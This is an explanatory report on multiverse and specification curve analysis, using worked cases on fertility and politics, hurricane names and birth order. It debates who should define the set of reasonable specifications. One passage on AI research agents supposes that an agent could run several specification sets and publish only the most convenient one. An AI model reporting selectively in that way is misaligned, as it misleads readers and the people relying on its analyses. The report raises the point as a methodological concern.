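# Who Defines the Set of Reasonable Specifications in a Multiverse Analysis

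## What a multiverse analysis is and why its limits matter

A multiverse analysis tests how far a statistical result depends on choices the analyst could reasonably have made differently. Researchers usually clean a dataset one way, fit one model and report one estimate, perhaps with a few variations in an appendix. In a multiverse analysis, they answer the same research question using every reasonable combination of data-processing and modelling choices, and they report every result. Steegen and colleagues named the method in 2016, but the economist Edward Leamer had already proposed in 1983 that researchers fit a regression with every possible combination of control variables and see whether the finding held throughout. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) groups eight such methods under the label "multiverse analysis". They differ mostly in which part of the analysis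 they vary and how they display the output.

### Decisions, options and specifications

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a job-training programme raises wages, and her data contain a few very large salaries. She could keep them, drop them or cap them at a ceiling. Each of these choices is an *option*, and a point in the analysis with more than one option is a *decision* (some papers say "fork"). Once she has chosen one option at every decision, including those about outliers, control variables and the type of regression, she has a *specification*, which is one complete analysis and gives one estimate.

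Five decisions with three options each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 specifications, and a sixth decision with three options makes it 729. The *grid* contains every combination of the admitted options. The *set* is all the specifications that the researcher admits, which often don't fill the grid because some combinations contradict themselves and the researcher removes them.

Linde and colleagues break the procedure into four steps: list the decisions that could vary, find legitimate alternatives for each, filter out the implausible or invalid combinations, and run whatever remains. The first three steps require judgement, and only the last is computation. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, had AI agents list the choices behind 324 finance papers, and the median paper had 26 decisions with 215 options in total. Even two options at each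 of 26 decisions would make about 67 million specifications. The median grid that the agents ran had 192, because one agent picked the four to eight decisions that it rated most consequential, crossed their options, and held every other decision fixed at a single option.

### The problem it was meant to solve

The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Many fields call a p-value below 0.05 "statistically significant", a convention meant to limit false positives to one in twenty tests where there is no real effect. That limit holds only if the researcher would have run the same analysis whatever the data looked like.

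That condition usually fails. Researchers have leeway over what to measure, whom to exclude, what to control for and when to stop collecting data. This leeway is called *researcher degrees of freedom*. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) argued that it raises the false-positive rate far above the nominal 5%. For example, if there is no effect, five independent tests have about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. Five analyses of the same dataset overlap, so the chance will usually be lower, but it will still exceed 5%.

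A researcher can make only sensible choices, run a single analysis and report it faithfully, and the p-value will still mislead if different data would have led her to different sensible choices. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the "garden of forking paths". In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman stress that the phrase describes ordinary research without a preregistered plan, including their own, and is not an accusation of misconduct.

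Preregistration, where researchers publish their analysis plan before they see the data, stops them from choosing an analysis based on its results, but one specification still represents many. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) point out in *Specification Curve* that if several valid analyses lead to different conclusions, a conventional plan commits the researcher blindly to one of those conclusions. By running all the analyses, she can at least see what the conclusion depends on.

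### A worked case: fertility, religion and politics

Steegen and colleagues demonstrated the method on a 2013 paper by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius, which reported that women's religiosity and political attitudes change with the menstrual cycle. Its two studies had 275 and 502 participants. The paper found that at high fertility, single women reported being less religious and women in relationships reported being more religious. In the second study, single women at high fertility also leaned more towards Obama over Romney, while women in relationships leaned more towards Romney.

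The raw data were questionnaire answers: the dates of a woman's last two periods, her typical cycle length, how sure she was of the dates, her relationship status. To get from there to "high fertility, single" the original researchers had to process the answers, and Steegen and colleagues varied five of the decisions involved:

- which cycle days count as high and low fertility (five options; the original used days 7–14 against days 17–25)
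- how to estimate the start of the next period, from which the cycle day is counted back (three options, of which only two were possible in Study 1)
- who counts as single (three options)
- whether to drop women with irregular cycles, and by which measure of cycle length (three options)
- whether to drop women who were unsure of their dates (two options)

Where they could, Steegen and colleagues took the options from other papers by the same research group, so that the original team could hardly call them unreasonable. Study 1 gives 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. In 60 of them, the cycle length used to exclude women conflicts with the one used to date the next period, which leaves 120 datasets. Study 2 gives 270 combinations, or 210 datasets after removing the same conflicts. The researchers then used the original statistical test on every dataset to check whether the effect of fertility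 differs between single and partnered women.

| Outcome | Datasets | Original p-value | Share with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, Study 1 | 120 | 0.012 | 6% |
| Religiosity, Study 2 | 210 | 0.004 | 42% |
| Fiscal attitudes, Study 2 | 210 | not significant | 8% |
| Social attitudes, Study 2 | 210 | 0.001 | 49% |
| Voting preference, Study 2 | 210 | 0.004 | 46% |
| Donation preference, Study 2 | 210 | 0.002 | 57% |

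The Study 1 result on religiosity does not hold up across the 120 datasets. Only seven reproduce it, close to the one in twenty that pure noise would produce on average, and the remaining p-values range from 0.05 to 1. The other four significant findings are harder to judge, since about half of the datasets support each of them.

For social attitudes, most of the variation in results comes from one questionnaire item. Participants could describe themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner", which might or might not mean single. The original paper counted these women as single, and nearly all of the 70 datasets that do the same give a significant result. None of the 70 datasets that count them as in a relationship gives a significant result, and the 70 that leave them out give mixed results. The 49% in the table is roughly the average across these three choices. Steegen and colleagues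 concluded that the field needed sharper theory and better measurement. A clearer question would have removed this choice and cut the 210 datasets to 70.

### How to read a specification curve

Steegen and colleagues displayed their results as histograms of p-values and as tiles coloured by significance. Simonsohn and colleagues introduced specification curve analysis, which this report treats as a form of multiverse analysis. It has its own plot and adds a formal statistical test. FORRT's *Specification Curve Analysis*, a glossary entry from an open-research training network, repeats a suggestion that these two features distinguish the method.

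The plot has two panels. The top panel shows each specification's estimate as a dot, usually with a confidence interval. The dots are ordered from the smallest estimate to the largest, which forms the curve. The bottom panel has one row for every option, with marks directly beneath each estimate to show which options were used.

Gassen (2019), in *11,264 Regressions in One Tidy Plot*, gives a typical example, which estimates how a 10% rise in national income relates to life expectancy at birth. The estimates run from a loss of 0.22 years to a gain of 0.73, and 80% of them are significantly positive. The top panel therefore shows that the relationship is usually positive, that its size varies a lot, and that some specifications reverse the sign. The marks below can suggest why. If the marks for one option cluster beneath the negative estimates and are rare elsewhere, that option is probably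 driving the reversal, and researchers can then debate whether it is a good one. Marks scattered evenly along a row suggest that the decision hardly matters.

Rohrer and colleagues warn against interpreting the 80% as an 80% chance that income and life expectancy are associated. They call this mistake the "illusion of probability", a term borrowed from a survey of multiverse visualisations. The specifications may not be equally credible, and they are not independent, because they reuse the same data and most of the same choices. Adding ten near-copies of one analysis would raise its share of the curve without adding any evidence.

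Simonsohn and colleagues formally test whether the whole curve is more extreme than one would expect if there were no effect. In an experiment with random assignment, they shuffle the column that records who received which treatment, which destroys any real link between treatment and outcome and leaves the rest of the data intact. They re-estimate every specification on the shuffled data, repeat the process many times, and compare the real curve with the shuffled ones. For data without random assignment, they use the bootstrap, a different resampling method. The test handles the overlap between specifications well, but it does not address the choice of which specifications to include. A different set gives a different curve and perhaps a different verdict.

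### Who decides what is reasonable?

If Steegen and colleagues had admitted only the original option for classifying the women who were "dating", almost every specification would have supported the claim about social attitudes, but none would have if they had admitted only the opposite option. Both options are defensible, and either analysis would have looked thorough because it would have reported all 70 of its specifications.

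The difficulty with multiverse analysis is that researchers still exercise discretion, now by picking a set of analyses instead of a single one. Linde and colleagues, who advocate the method, concede that selecting the important combinations "itself constitutes an additional layer of researcher degrees of freedom". Simonsohn and colleagues offer conditions for a reasonable specification (consistent with the theory, statistically valid, not redundant with the others), but they expect competent researchers to apply them differently and end up with different sets. Rohrer and colleagues suspect that "every researcher may end up with their own multiverse".

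How much this matters depends on what the analysis is for. Rohrer and colleagues regard the fertility reanalysis as a critique of a particular study. For that purpose, the right set contains the specifications those researchers might plausibly have used, and their earlier papers are a fair guide to it. Someone who wants to know whether fertility really affects political attitudes needs a set that is right in some stronger sense, and often there is no earlier work to copy it from. Leaving out good specifications hides real uncertainty, while including poor ones can obscure a sound finding, a problem known as dilution. Multiverse analyses have also grown. Rohrer and colleagues note that some now include thousands or even billions of models, too many for a reader to check individually.

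Openly listing the specifications is still better than choosing one without disclosing the alternatives. Simonsohn and colleagues argue convincingly that the list helps people who disagree see whether they differ over which analyses are valid, or largely agree on that and merely reported different ones. But somebody has to decide what goes on the list, and there are five main ways to do it. The researcher running the study could choose the options and defend each in writing. Researchers could use theory to fix the estimand (the exact quantity the analysis is meant to estimate) and admit only specifications that estimate it. They could admit nearly every feasible specification and weight the results statistically, based for instance on how well each model fits the data. People outside the study, with no stake in the answer, could set the limits. Or AI agents could do it in separate roles,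 so that no agent decides whether to include an option it proposed.

Until recently, this question had little practical importance because reanalysing data took so much work. Gao and Xiao's finance study cites replication teams that needed an average of 13 active days per article, even with the original data and code. One finance project that had many independent teams analyse the same data took 343 researchers and the equivalent of 27 years of work.

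Research agents, AI systems that plan, run and report an analysis with little human direction, have removed most of that cost. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, applied a team of agents to ten published papers, using 100 to 250 specifications for most of them. Each paper took 2.0 to 4.9 hours of agent time and cost $28 to $96. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested agents that each fitted 100 specifications and then chose one to report. Each agent took roughly 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

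At those prices an agent, or a person directing one, could draw up several sets of specifications, run them all and publish the one with the most convenient results. Miao and colleagues worry about this kind of selection in single analyses, because a hand-picked specification can use standard methods, reasonable controls and reproducible code, and the final report doesn't show that it was hand-picked. A hand-picked set could be harder to spot, because readers would see a couple of hundred results, including some that go against the claim, and would have little reason to ask what had been left out.

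## The view that the researcher should choose and justify the set

By default, the researcher running the study chooses the set. Mathematical work on the method tends to assume this choice has already been made. For example, *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) starts from a fixed, finite set of specifications, which the researcher has usually supplied before the analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues explicitly defend letting the researcher choose and offer rules for doing so.

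### Why leave it to the researcher

Simonsohn and colleagues hold that "only an expert, not an algorithm" can work out which analyses the theory justifies and the data can support. They think nobody can remove all subjectivity, and they don't want to. They want to stop arbitrary choices from driving a result while leaving principled choices alone, so a researcher who believes an analysis is wrong doesn't have to run it.

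In exchange, the researcher has to report every specification she considers reasonable. Simonsohn and colleagues put the usual number of specifications in a paper at somewhere between one and 20, and the reader can't tell how many others the researcher tried. They argue that selective reporting is harder to hide in a whole family of analyses. A researcher can bias a single estimate by finding one flattering specification, but to bias a grid she has to leave out entire options. Dropping one of two regression models, for instance, removes half of the specifications, and a reader from the same field may well notice that a standard model is missing. A critic who disagrees can also add the missing option and rerun the analysis, which takes little effort now that AI agents can do the work.

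Simonsohn and colleagues admit that nobody thinks of every valid analysis at once. A researcher may look back at her specification curve and realise that she could also have used a different regression model or time window. They defend the method as less imperfect than the alternatives they know of.

### Three conditions for a reasonable specification

Their main example is a 2014 paper in which Kiju Jung and colleagues claimed that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, and proposed that this is because people find such names less threatening and take fewer precautions. Yong (2014), in *Do female hurricanes really kill more people than male ones?*, reported that the data covered 94 hurricanes that hit the United States between 1950 and 2012. According to Jung and colleagues, renaming a severe storm from Charley to Eloise could nearly triple its death toll.

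A reasonable specification must first be consistent with the theory under test. Scoring names by how old-fashioned they sound would not meet this requirement, because Jung's theory is about femininity.

The researcher must also expect the specification to be statistically valid. Poisson regression, a common model for counts, assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean. Hurricane deaths range from zero to 1,833, and their variance is far larger than their mean, so the model would produce p-values that are too small. In the supplement to the published version of their paper, Simonsohn and colleagues simulated count data that broke the Poisson assumption and contained no effect. Poisson regression gave a significant result more than 40% of the time, rather than the 5% expected of a valid test.

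The last condition is that no specification in the set should be redundant with another. Analysts often add a small constant to a skewed variable before taking its logarithm, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Log(x + 1) and log(x + 1.1) are both legitimate and give almost the same answer, so the set should contain only one of them.

The conditions are easiest to apply in extreme cases like these. Simonsohn and colleagues give no threshold for how similar two specifications must be before one is redundant, or for how doubtful an assumption must be before a model is invalid, so applying the conditions depends mostly on the researcher's judgement.

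### Are hurricanes with female names deadlier?

Simonsohn and colleagues identified five major decisions in Jung's analysis, some of which contain more than one choice. The table separates them.

| Decision | Options admitted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Storms with extreme death tolls | keep all; drop Katrina; drop Katrina and Audrey | 3 |
| Storms with extreme damage | keep all; drop the top one, two or three | 4 |
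| Measure of femininity | rating from 1 to 11; male or female | 2 |
| Regression model | negative binomial; linear regression on log(deaths + 1) | 2 |
| Measure of damage | dollars; log of dollars | 2 |
| Form of the prediction | five in which the effect of the name grows with the damage; one in which it does not | 6 |
| Control for time | none; year; before or after 1979 | 3 |

Multiplying the last column gives 1,728 specifications.

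Jung's team had dropped Katrina and Audrey after running the regressions with them included, because the model fitted poorly. Simonsohn and colleagues considered it reasonable to drop fewer storms because they thought those two were valid data. They justified the linear model on the grounds that a well-cited paper on disaster deaths had used it and that linear models tolerate many violated assumptions. They also answered a published objection to taking logs of counts by pointing out that it rested on simulations in which the data followed a standard count model, when the point in doubt was whether real deaths follow such a model.

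For the measure of femininity, they needed ratings for the two dropped storms, so they surveyed 32 people about all 94 names. The new ratings had a correlation of 0.98 with Jung's overall, but only 0.67 among male names and 0.83 among female names. Apart from noise, the 11-point scale apparently captures little more than whether a name is male or female. That is a good reason to admit the simpler male-or-female measure, and it took someone working closely with the data to find it.

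Simonsohn and colleagues gave their longest defence for the form of the prediction. Jung's team had tested whether femininity matters more in more damaging storms, reasoning that failing to prepare for a harmless storm kills nobody. Simonsohn and colleagues accepted this but also included a simpler test of whether feminine names are associated with more deaths. They gave several reasons, including that Jung's team had worded its own hypothesis that way and that 90% of the hurricanes had killed at least one person.

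The blog post *Female hurricane names* points out that essentially all hurricanes had female names until 1978, so male names cluster in later years. Without a control for time, anything else that changed how deadly hurricanes were over those decades could look like an effect of the name.

The estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 additional deaths for a feminine name. Of the 1,728 specifications, 1,704 had the sign Jung predicted, but only 37 were statistically significant.

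This helped with a stalled dispute. After the original paper came out, the same journal printed four critical letters with conflicting objections. One objection was that the model lacked a control involving damage, and another was that damage shouldn't be in the model at all. Simonsohn and colleagues showed that readers didn't have to settle this, because even with Jung's choice of storms and treatment of damage, changing almost any other decision made the effect non-significant. By their count, nearly 1,700 specifications removed the effect and 37 kept it.

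Simonsohn and colleagues chose this set when they reanalysed public data on a claim made by other researchers. The example therefore shows how well a critic can answer a published finding, but it is weaker evidence about how researchers behave when they choose a set for their own hypothesis.

### What the joint test can and cannot certify

The real specification curve looked like what chance would produce when Simonsohn and colleagues compared it with 500 datasets in which they had shuffled the hurricane names. In the real data, 1,704 estimates had the predicted sign, but the share of estimates that agreed on one sign was often about as high in the shuffled data (p = 0.156). Thirty-seven of the real results were significant, and 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets had at least as many (p = 0.85).

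Each of these p-values depends on which specifications are in the set. If someone had included only the 37 significant ones, all of them would support the claim, fewer shuffled datasets would match that result, and the p-value would drop, perhaps by a lot. The test shuffles the names but doesn't repeat the selection of specifications. It also assumes that any storm could have received any name, which is hard to reconcile with three decades of female names.

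Their other example gives the opposite result and shows how easily near-copies get into a set. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to employers and found that applicants with distinctively Black names received fewer calls back. Simonsohn and colleagues ran 90 specifications, built from two regression models, three samples (men, women or both) and 15 measures of CV quality. All 90 agreed with the finding and 85 were significant, which none of the shuffled datasets matched. But they had designed the 15 quality measures to test a different claim, that Black applicants gain less from a better CV, and reused the set "for ease of exposition". For the claim about calls back, the choice of quality measure probably makes little difference, because the experimenters assigned quality at random. In that case there were only about six different analyses, and 85 out of 90 is less informative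 than it seems. The finding may be sound, but the specifications strain the non-redundancy rule that the same paper introduced.

### The right set depends on the purpose

Rohrer and colleagues distinguish three purposes for a multiverse analysis: to criticise a study, to persuade readers of a conclusion, and to find out what is true. They argue that each purpose needs a different set.

Critics such as Steegen and colleagues, who reanalyzed the fertility study, may include any specification the original researchers could plausibly have used, even ones the critics consider poor practice. Rohrer and colleagues would even let critics mix specifications with different estimands, if the original researchers might have tried them. Research questions stated in words are often vague, and researchers who can choose afterwards exactly which quantity they were estimating have one more way to reach a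 significant result.

Gelman, who helped introduce multiverse analysis, calls it "more of a rhetorical tool" for seeing what can go wrong when researchers pick out one analysis, and has no plans to use it in his own research (*On the poor statistical properties of the P-curve meta-analytic procedure*, 2025).

Rohrer has used specification curve analysis to persuade others in a long-running debate among psychologists over whether firstborns differ in personality from their younger siblings. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Run All the Models! Dealing With Data Analytic Flexibility*, she describes the literature, which a reviewer called "a complete mess". One study had found effects only when it defined a firstborn as the first child of their sex in the family, and another only among anxious people. Rohrer and two co-authors ran a specification curve analysis on narrow traits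 such as risk-taking. For almost all of these traits, the vast majority of specifications showed no significant difference by birth order. The curves also showed which specifications someone could pick to claim nearly any result.

This works only if the results mostly agree and readers accept the set. A reader who trusts any one of the specifications can then reason that the choice hardly matters. A reader who thinks half of them measure the wrong thing can object to hundreds of analyses. Such a disagreement arose over teenagers and technology, where two teams ran specification curves on the same datasets and reached opposing conclusions. Jessica Hullman (2026), in *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, sees no reason to expect people to agree on a multiverse analysis more easily than on a single analysis, and compares it to getting a group to agree on a twelve-course tasting menu instead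 of pizza toppings.

Inference is the most demanding purpose, because the specifications have to estimate the same thing. If their estimands differ, the spread of results mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about which question to ask. Differences in control variables are the usual cause. Whether to control for income in a study of schooling and health depends on whether income is a cause of schooling or a result of it, and running the analysis both ways doesn't settle which. Rohrer and colleagues suspect that the method appeals to researchers partly because it lets them avoid committing to a causal account.

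Simonsohn and colleagues are closer to this position than one might expect. They note that adding a control variable often changes what an estimate means, whereas changing the rule for outliers usually doesn't, and they intend the method mainly for the second kind of choice. But their hurricane set contains both a test of whether feminine names are associated with more deaths and tests of whether that association strengthens with damage. They make the estimates comparable by converting each one into additional deaths for a storm with average characteristics. It is debatable whether the converted estimates are all answers to the same question. This hardly matters for a critique of Jung's paper, but it does matter to someone who wants to know how people respond to hurricane names.

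The case for leaving the set to the researcher is therefore stronger for a critic than for someone using the method for inference. A critic can check her set against other people's published choices, while someone using the method for inference often has only her own understanding of the theory and usually has the most to gain from a particular answer.

### Does disclosure keep the researcher honest?

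Rohrer and colleagues worry that, without preregistration, researchers may decide which specifications are equivalent based on whether they support the result or are easy to explain. The three conditions offer limited protection, since a researcher who has seen the estimates can usually find a theoretical objection to an option she dislikes. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, propose sorting decisions by whether their options are equivalent, but this relies on the same researcher's judgement. Researchers could also run an entire multiverse analysis and leave it out of the paper if the results disappoint them, as they can with any robustness check.

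A defender of this view could reply that disclosure lets readers contest the researcher's choices, and I think the hurricane study supports this for options the researcher discusses. Simonsohn and colleagues kept to Jung's list of Atlantic hurricanes. They could have added named tropical storms, which would have more than doubled the sample, hurricanes elsewhere in the world, or three Atlantic hurricanes missing from the list. They called such a check "sensible and straightforward" but skipped it because few papers can expand their data so easily, a reason unrelated to the three conditions. Improbable Research's *Count the tempestuous assumptions* (2014) quotes a later critique by Gary Smith of Pomona College, who objected that Jung's claim rested on "narrowly defined" data. Anyone who shares his concern can see from the supplement that the 1,728 specifications don't address it, and can add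 the other storms.

However, the three conditions don't require a researcher to list the options she rejected. Simonsohn and colleagues voluntarily reported rejecting the extra storms and a more complicated count model that they judged unnecessary. A researcher can most easily leave out an option for a bad reason when nobody mentions it, because a critic must then notice the gap unaided, which takes much the same expertise that justified leaving the choice to the researcher.

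Disclosure can also be formally complete but hard to use. The supplement's written list shows six ways of dropping storms, which would give 864 specifications instead of 1,728. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, replotted the same grid and treated extreme deaths and extreme damage as separate decisions, which gives 12 ways and the correct total. A critic working only from the written list would rebuild half the set, although the published code should settle the matter. The original plot shows only 300 of the estimates, made up of the 50 highest, the 50 lowest and a random 200. Linde, Sun and Chan find that readers can barely connect an estimate to the choices behind it even with 144 specifications. They also cite a review that found little attention to individual specifications in about a quarter of multiverse analyses.

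Critics have discretion too. Bryan et al. (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, argued that people who re-test a finding can make choices that wrongly discredit it. A critic's rival set therefore deserves the same scrutiny as the original, and when the two conflict, the researcher-led approach provides no one to decide between them.

One easy improvement would be to require researchers to list the options they rejected, with a reason for each, before they see any estimates. Simonsohn and colleagues needed only a few paragraphs to explain why they left out the extra storms and the other model. Critics could use such a list to find the choices to examine, though two competent researchers could still disagree about which options belong.

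## The view that only specifications answering the same question belong

Because such disagreements are hard to settle, critics of multiverse analysis have looked for a stricter test than whether an option seems reasonable. Del Giudice and Gangestad would admit two options to the same set only if they are equivalent, meaning that there is good reason, before anyone sees the results, to expect both to estimate the same effect about equally well. A widely used option can fail this test because a better measure is available or because it answers a slightly different question.

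Del Giudice and Gangestad worry that poor specifications can greatly outnumber good ones. Suppose an analysis has five decisions with two options each, and the researcher could have worked out in advance which option was better at every decision. Combining the options in every possible way gives 32 specifications, and only one of them, about 3%, takes the better option every time. With three options per decision, it is one in 243, or 0.4%. The mean or median of all these specifications is a poor guide to the effect, but their number makes the analysis look thorough. Del Giudice and Gangestad think that dismissing real effects because of such an analysis can hold science back as much as publishing false ones.

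### Three kinds of nonequivalence

*Measurement nonequivalence* means that the options measure the same thing with different accuracy. Psychologists describe this accuracy with two numbers. Reliability is the share of a measure's variance that is signal rather than noise. Validity is the correlation between the measure and what the researcher wants to measure. If all the signal is relevant, validity is the square root of reliability.

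Suppose the true correlation between a predictor and an outcome is 0.30, and a researcher measures the predictor perfectly. If her outcome measure has a reliability of 0.81, she will on average observe a correlation of 0.30 × √0.81 = 0.27. If its reliability is 0.25, she will on average observe 0.30 × √0.25 = 0.15. In a sample of 100 people, the better measure would give a significant result about 78% of the time and the worse one about 32%. A multiverse analysis that included both measures would seem to show that the finding depends on how the outcome is defined, when the measures differ only in how much noise they contain.

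Gaps of this size occur in published work. Orben and Przybylski, one of the two teams that disagreed over teenagers and technology, measured well-being partly with a 25-item questionnaire whose reliability is about 0.80. Their set also included more than 15,000 shortened measures, each a single item or a small combination of items from their questionnaires. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that one of the 25 items has a reliability of about 0.14, and four items together about 0.39. By the square-root rule, a true correlation would shrink to about 37% of its size when measured with a single item, and to about 89% with the full questionnaire.

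Combining several indicators usually increases validity. Four indicators that each have a validity of 0.60 produce a composite with a validity of 0.83. If two of the four have no validity, the composite's validity drops to 0.55, lower than that of either valid indicator alone. A set of specifications that includes every combination of indicators will therefore show a spread of results the researcher could have predicted.

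*Effect nonequivalence* means that the options estimate different effects, usually because their control variables differ. Del Giudice and Gangestad illustrate this with a fictional study of whether inflammation causes depression. Age is a *confounder* because it affects both, so an analysis that ignores age gives a biased estimate. Pain is a *mediator* because inflammation causes pain, and pain causes depression. If the researcher controls for pain, she estimates only the direct effect of inflammation, the part that doesn't run through pain, instead of the total effect. Fatigue is a *collider*, meaning that inflammation and depression both cause it. Controlling for a collider creates a false association. Among equally tired people, those with little inflammation tend to be tired for some other reason, such as depression, so inflammation will appear to go with less depression.

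In the mediator case, the grid mixes two effects. Suppose the total effect is 0.30 and half of it runs through the mediator. Specifications that leave the mediator out estimate 0.30, and those that control for it estimate 0.15. If the grid contains equal numbers of each, the mean is 0.225, which estimates neither the total effect nor the direct one. If the researcher adds a second, equally good way of coding the mediator, two-thirds of the specifications control for it and the mean drops to 0.20, although both effects are unchanged.

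Some researchers have built large sets this way. Patel and colleagues (2015) estimated how various factors predict death while controlling for every combination of 13 variables, including heart disease, diabetes and physical activity. Depending on the factor, any of these could be a confounder or a mediator. Del Giudice and Gangestad argue that the estimates were bound to change with the controls, and that readers shouldn't take this variation as a sign of instability.

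*Power or precision nonequivalence* means that the options estimate the same effect with different amounts of information. In one study of social class and generosity, the exclusion rules left anywhere from 114 to 300 participants. The smallest sample would give a confidence interval about 1.6 times as wide as the largest, so an effect could lose significance in the smallest sample for that reason alone. Del Giudice and Gangestad mention that options can also be nonequivalent in outlier criteria, transformations of variables and the choice of statistical model, and they don't claim that their three kinds cover everything.

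### Type E, Type N and Type U decisions

The researcher then sorts each decision into one of three types, which determines what she may do with its options.

| Type | When it applies | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| E (principled equivalence) | Evidence or theory suggests that the options measure equally well, target the same effect and are about equally precise | Cross the options in one set |
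| N (principled nonequivalence) | Evidence or theory suggests that some options are better | Keep the better options and run the others, if at all, as a separate analysis |
| U (uncertainty) | The options may well differ, but the researcher can't tell which is better | Run the options separately and treat the analysis as exploratory |

Researchers are most likely to confuse Type U with Type E, because in both cases they have no reason to prefer one option. The choice shouldn't matter in a Type E decision, but in a Type U decision it may matter a great deal, and the researcher doesn't know which option is right. For example, whether to count women who were "dating" as single in the fertility study looks like a Type U decision, which would mean reporting three sets of 70 datasets instead of one set of 210 with a 49% share supported.

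Del Giudice and Gangestad also ask the researcher to consider, after seeing the results of a Type U decision, whether she can now make a convincing case for one option. If she can't, they want her to say what further data she would need to decide between the options.

### What happened in the simulated data

Del Giudice and Gangestad tested their argument on simulated data, where they knew the true effect. They generated 300 participants from the inflammation model and set the direct effect on depression at 0.20, so that a rise of one standard deviation in inflammation raises depression by 0.20 standard deviations. They simulated four blood markers of inflammation, three with a validity of 0.60 and one with a validity of 0.20. To imitate laboratory errors, they replaced three values of each marker with extreme ones.

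They first built a set mechanically, generating as many options as they could at three decisions:

- the predictor, with 19 options (each marker alone, each marker with the other three as controls, and every combination of two, three or four markers)
- the controls, with 16 options (every subset of age, pain, fatigue and a gene variant linked to inflammation)
- outliers, with four options (keep everyone, or apply one of three common cutoffs)

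This gives 19 × 16 × 4 = 1,216 specifications.

They then judged that combining markers is better than using one, which makes this a Type N decision. They treated including or leaving out the weak fourth marker as Type E, because the choice lowers the composite's validity by about 0.06 at worst. They judged that excluding some outliers is better than keeping them all, but that the three cutoffs are interchangeable, since they leave between 283 and 289 participants. They had to control for age and pain because the target was the direct effect, and they left out the gene variant because it could reduce precision.

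For fatigue, they pretended not to know the true model. The analysis should leave fatigue out if it is a collider but control for it if it is a second mediator, again because the target is the direct effect. They treated this as a Type U decision and built two sets of six specifications, with each set combining two composites and three cutoffs.

| Set | Specifications | Share with p < 0.05 | Median p-value | Median effect | Range of effects |
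|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical grid | 1,216 | 27% | 0.194 | 0.01 | −0.16 to 0.25 |
| Fatigue left out (the true model) | 6 | 100% | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.14 to 0.16 |
| Fatigue as a control | 6 | 0% | 0.733 | −0.02 | −0.04 to 0.01 |

A real effect is almost completely hidden in the mechanical grid, where the median is close to zero and the significant results point in both directions. The six specifications from the true model give similar estimates, which fall short of 0.20 mostly because the markers measure inflammation imperfectly. A composite of the three good markers has a validity of about 0.79, which would shrink 0.20 to about 0.16. Together, the two small sets make up about 1% of the grid.

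How much this proves depends on whether real researchers build grids like that one. Del Giudice and Gangestad meant to imitate a mechanical approach, and Simonsohn and colleagues' general advice against mixing different sets of controls would already have excluded much of their grid. The specification curve for the full grid also showed that estimates tended to turn negative when fatigue was a control, and Del Giudice and Gangestad concede that most researchers would probably notice. Sorting the specifications shows more clearly than the curve that whether to control for fatigue is the only choice that matters, whereas in the full grid the markers and the other controls seemed to matter as well.

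The sorting also doesn't produce an answer, because a real researcher would finish with one set that supports the claim and another that doesn't. Del Giudice and Gangestad note that the two causal models predict the same conditional relations among the variables, so she couldn't choose between them by how well they fit the data. She would need an experiment or a better theory of fatigue.

### Why the estimand has to come first

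Del Giudice and Gangestad could decide whether to control for pain only because they had already chosen the direct effect as their target. If they had wanted the total effect, they would have had to leave pain out. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart argued more generally in *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021) that researchers should state the research question as an estimand before they fit any model. Okubo (2026), in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, quotes their principle that robustness across sets of controls "only matters for those sets which credibly identify the causal effect".

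Analyses that look like ordinary alternatives can have different estimands. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2026), in *Identification multiplicity across study designs*, imagine several analyses of one medical treatment. One adjusts for how ill patients were at the start and estimates the average effect in the whole population. Another compares changes over time with those in an untreated group and estimates the effect on people who received the treatment. A third uses differences in doctors' prescribing habits and may estimate only the effect on patients whose treatment depends on which doctor they see. A fourth compares treated and untreated patients who survived to the follow-up visit. Because the treatment may influence who survives, this comparison may not be a causal effect for any fixed group. All four could report results in the same units, and a researcher could easily list them as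 options under a decision called "method".

García Meixide and Ríos Insua split the gap between an analysis and the target into two parts:

gap = (what the analysis gives − the effect it would identify if its assumptions held) + (that effect − the target)

They call the first bracket the identification discrepancy, which is the bias from failed assumptions, and the second the target difference. In the mediator example, suppose the researcher wants the total effect, which is 0.30, and the specification that controls for the mediator gives 0.15. If that specification's assumptions hold, the whole gap of −0.15 is a target difference, because 0.15 is the correct direct effect. But if something else affects both the mediator and the outcome, as poor sleep might affect both pain and depression, controlling for the mediator also introduces bias. For this reason, Okubo warns that controlling for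 a mediator doesn't by itself identify the direct effect. A researcher who has settled on the total effect can exclude the specification either way, but one who hasn't settled on a target can't say whether the gap is an error or comes from answering a different question.

The same account explains what is wrong with the 0.225. García Meixide and Ríos Insua allow an average of several analyses to keep a causal meaning only if the analyses all identify one target, or if the researcher declares which effects she is averaging and how much weight each gets, as when she weights the effect in each part of a population by that part's size. She can also draw weaker conclusions from weaker premises, such as that at least one analysis is valid. The 0.225 meets none of these conditions, since its weights come from the number of options someone happened to list.

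*E-Values For Multiplicity Control In Multiverse Analysis* (2026), which covers formal testing across many specifications, likewise advises against reporting an average effect unless the specifications are interchangeable, which is fairly rare. Its example is again the data on teenagers. An earlier analysis averaged over all treatments and outcomes and found an effect too small to matter in practice, but some individual pairs of treatment and outcome showed strong associations.

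### Why the data cannot choose the controls

As in the example of schooling, income and health, whether a control belongs depends on what causes what, which an automatic search through the data can't determine. A mediator often predicts the outcome very well, so a method that selects good predictors will tend to include it.

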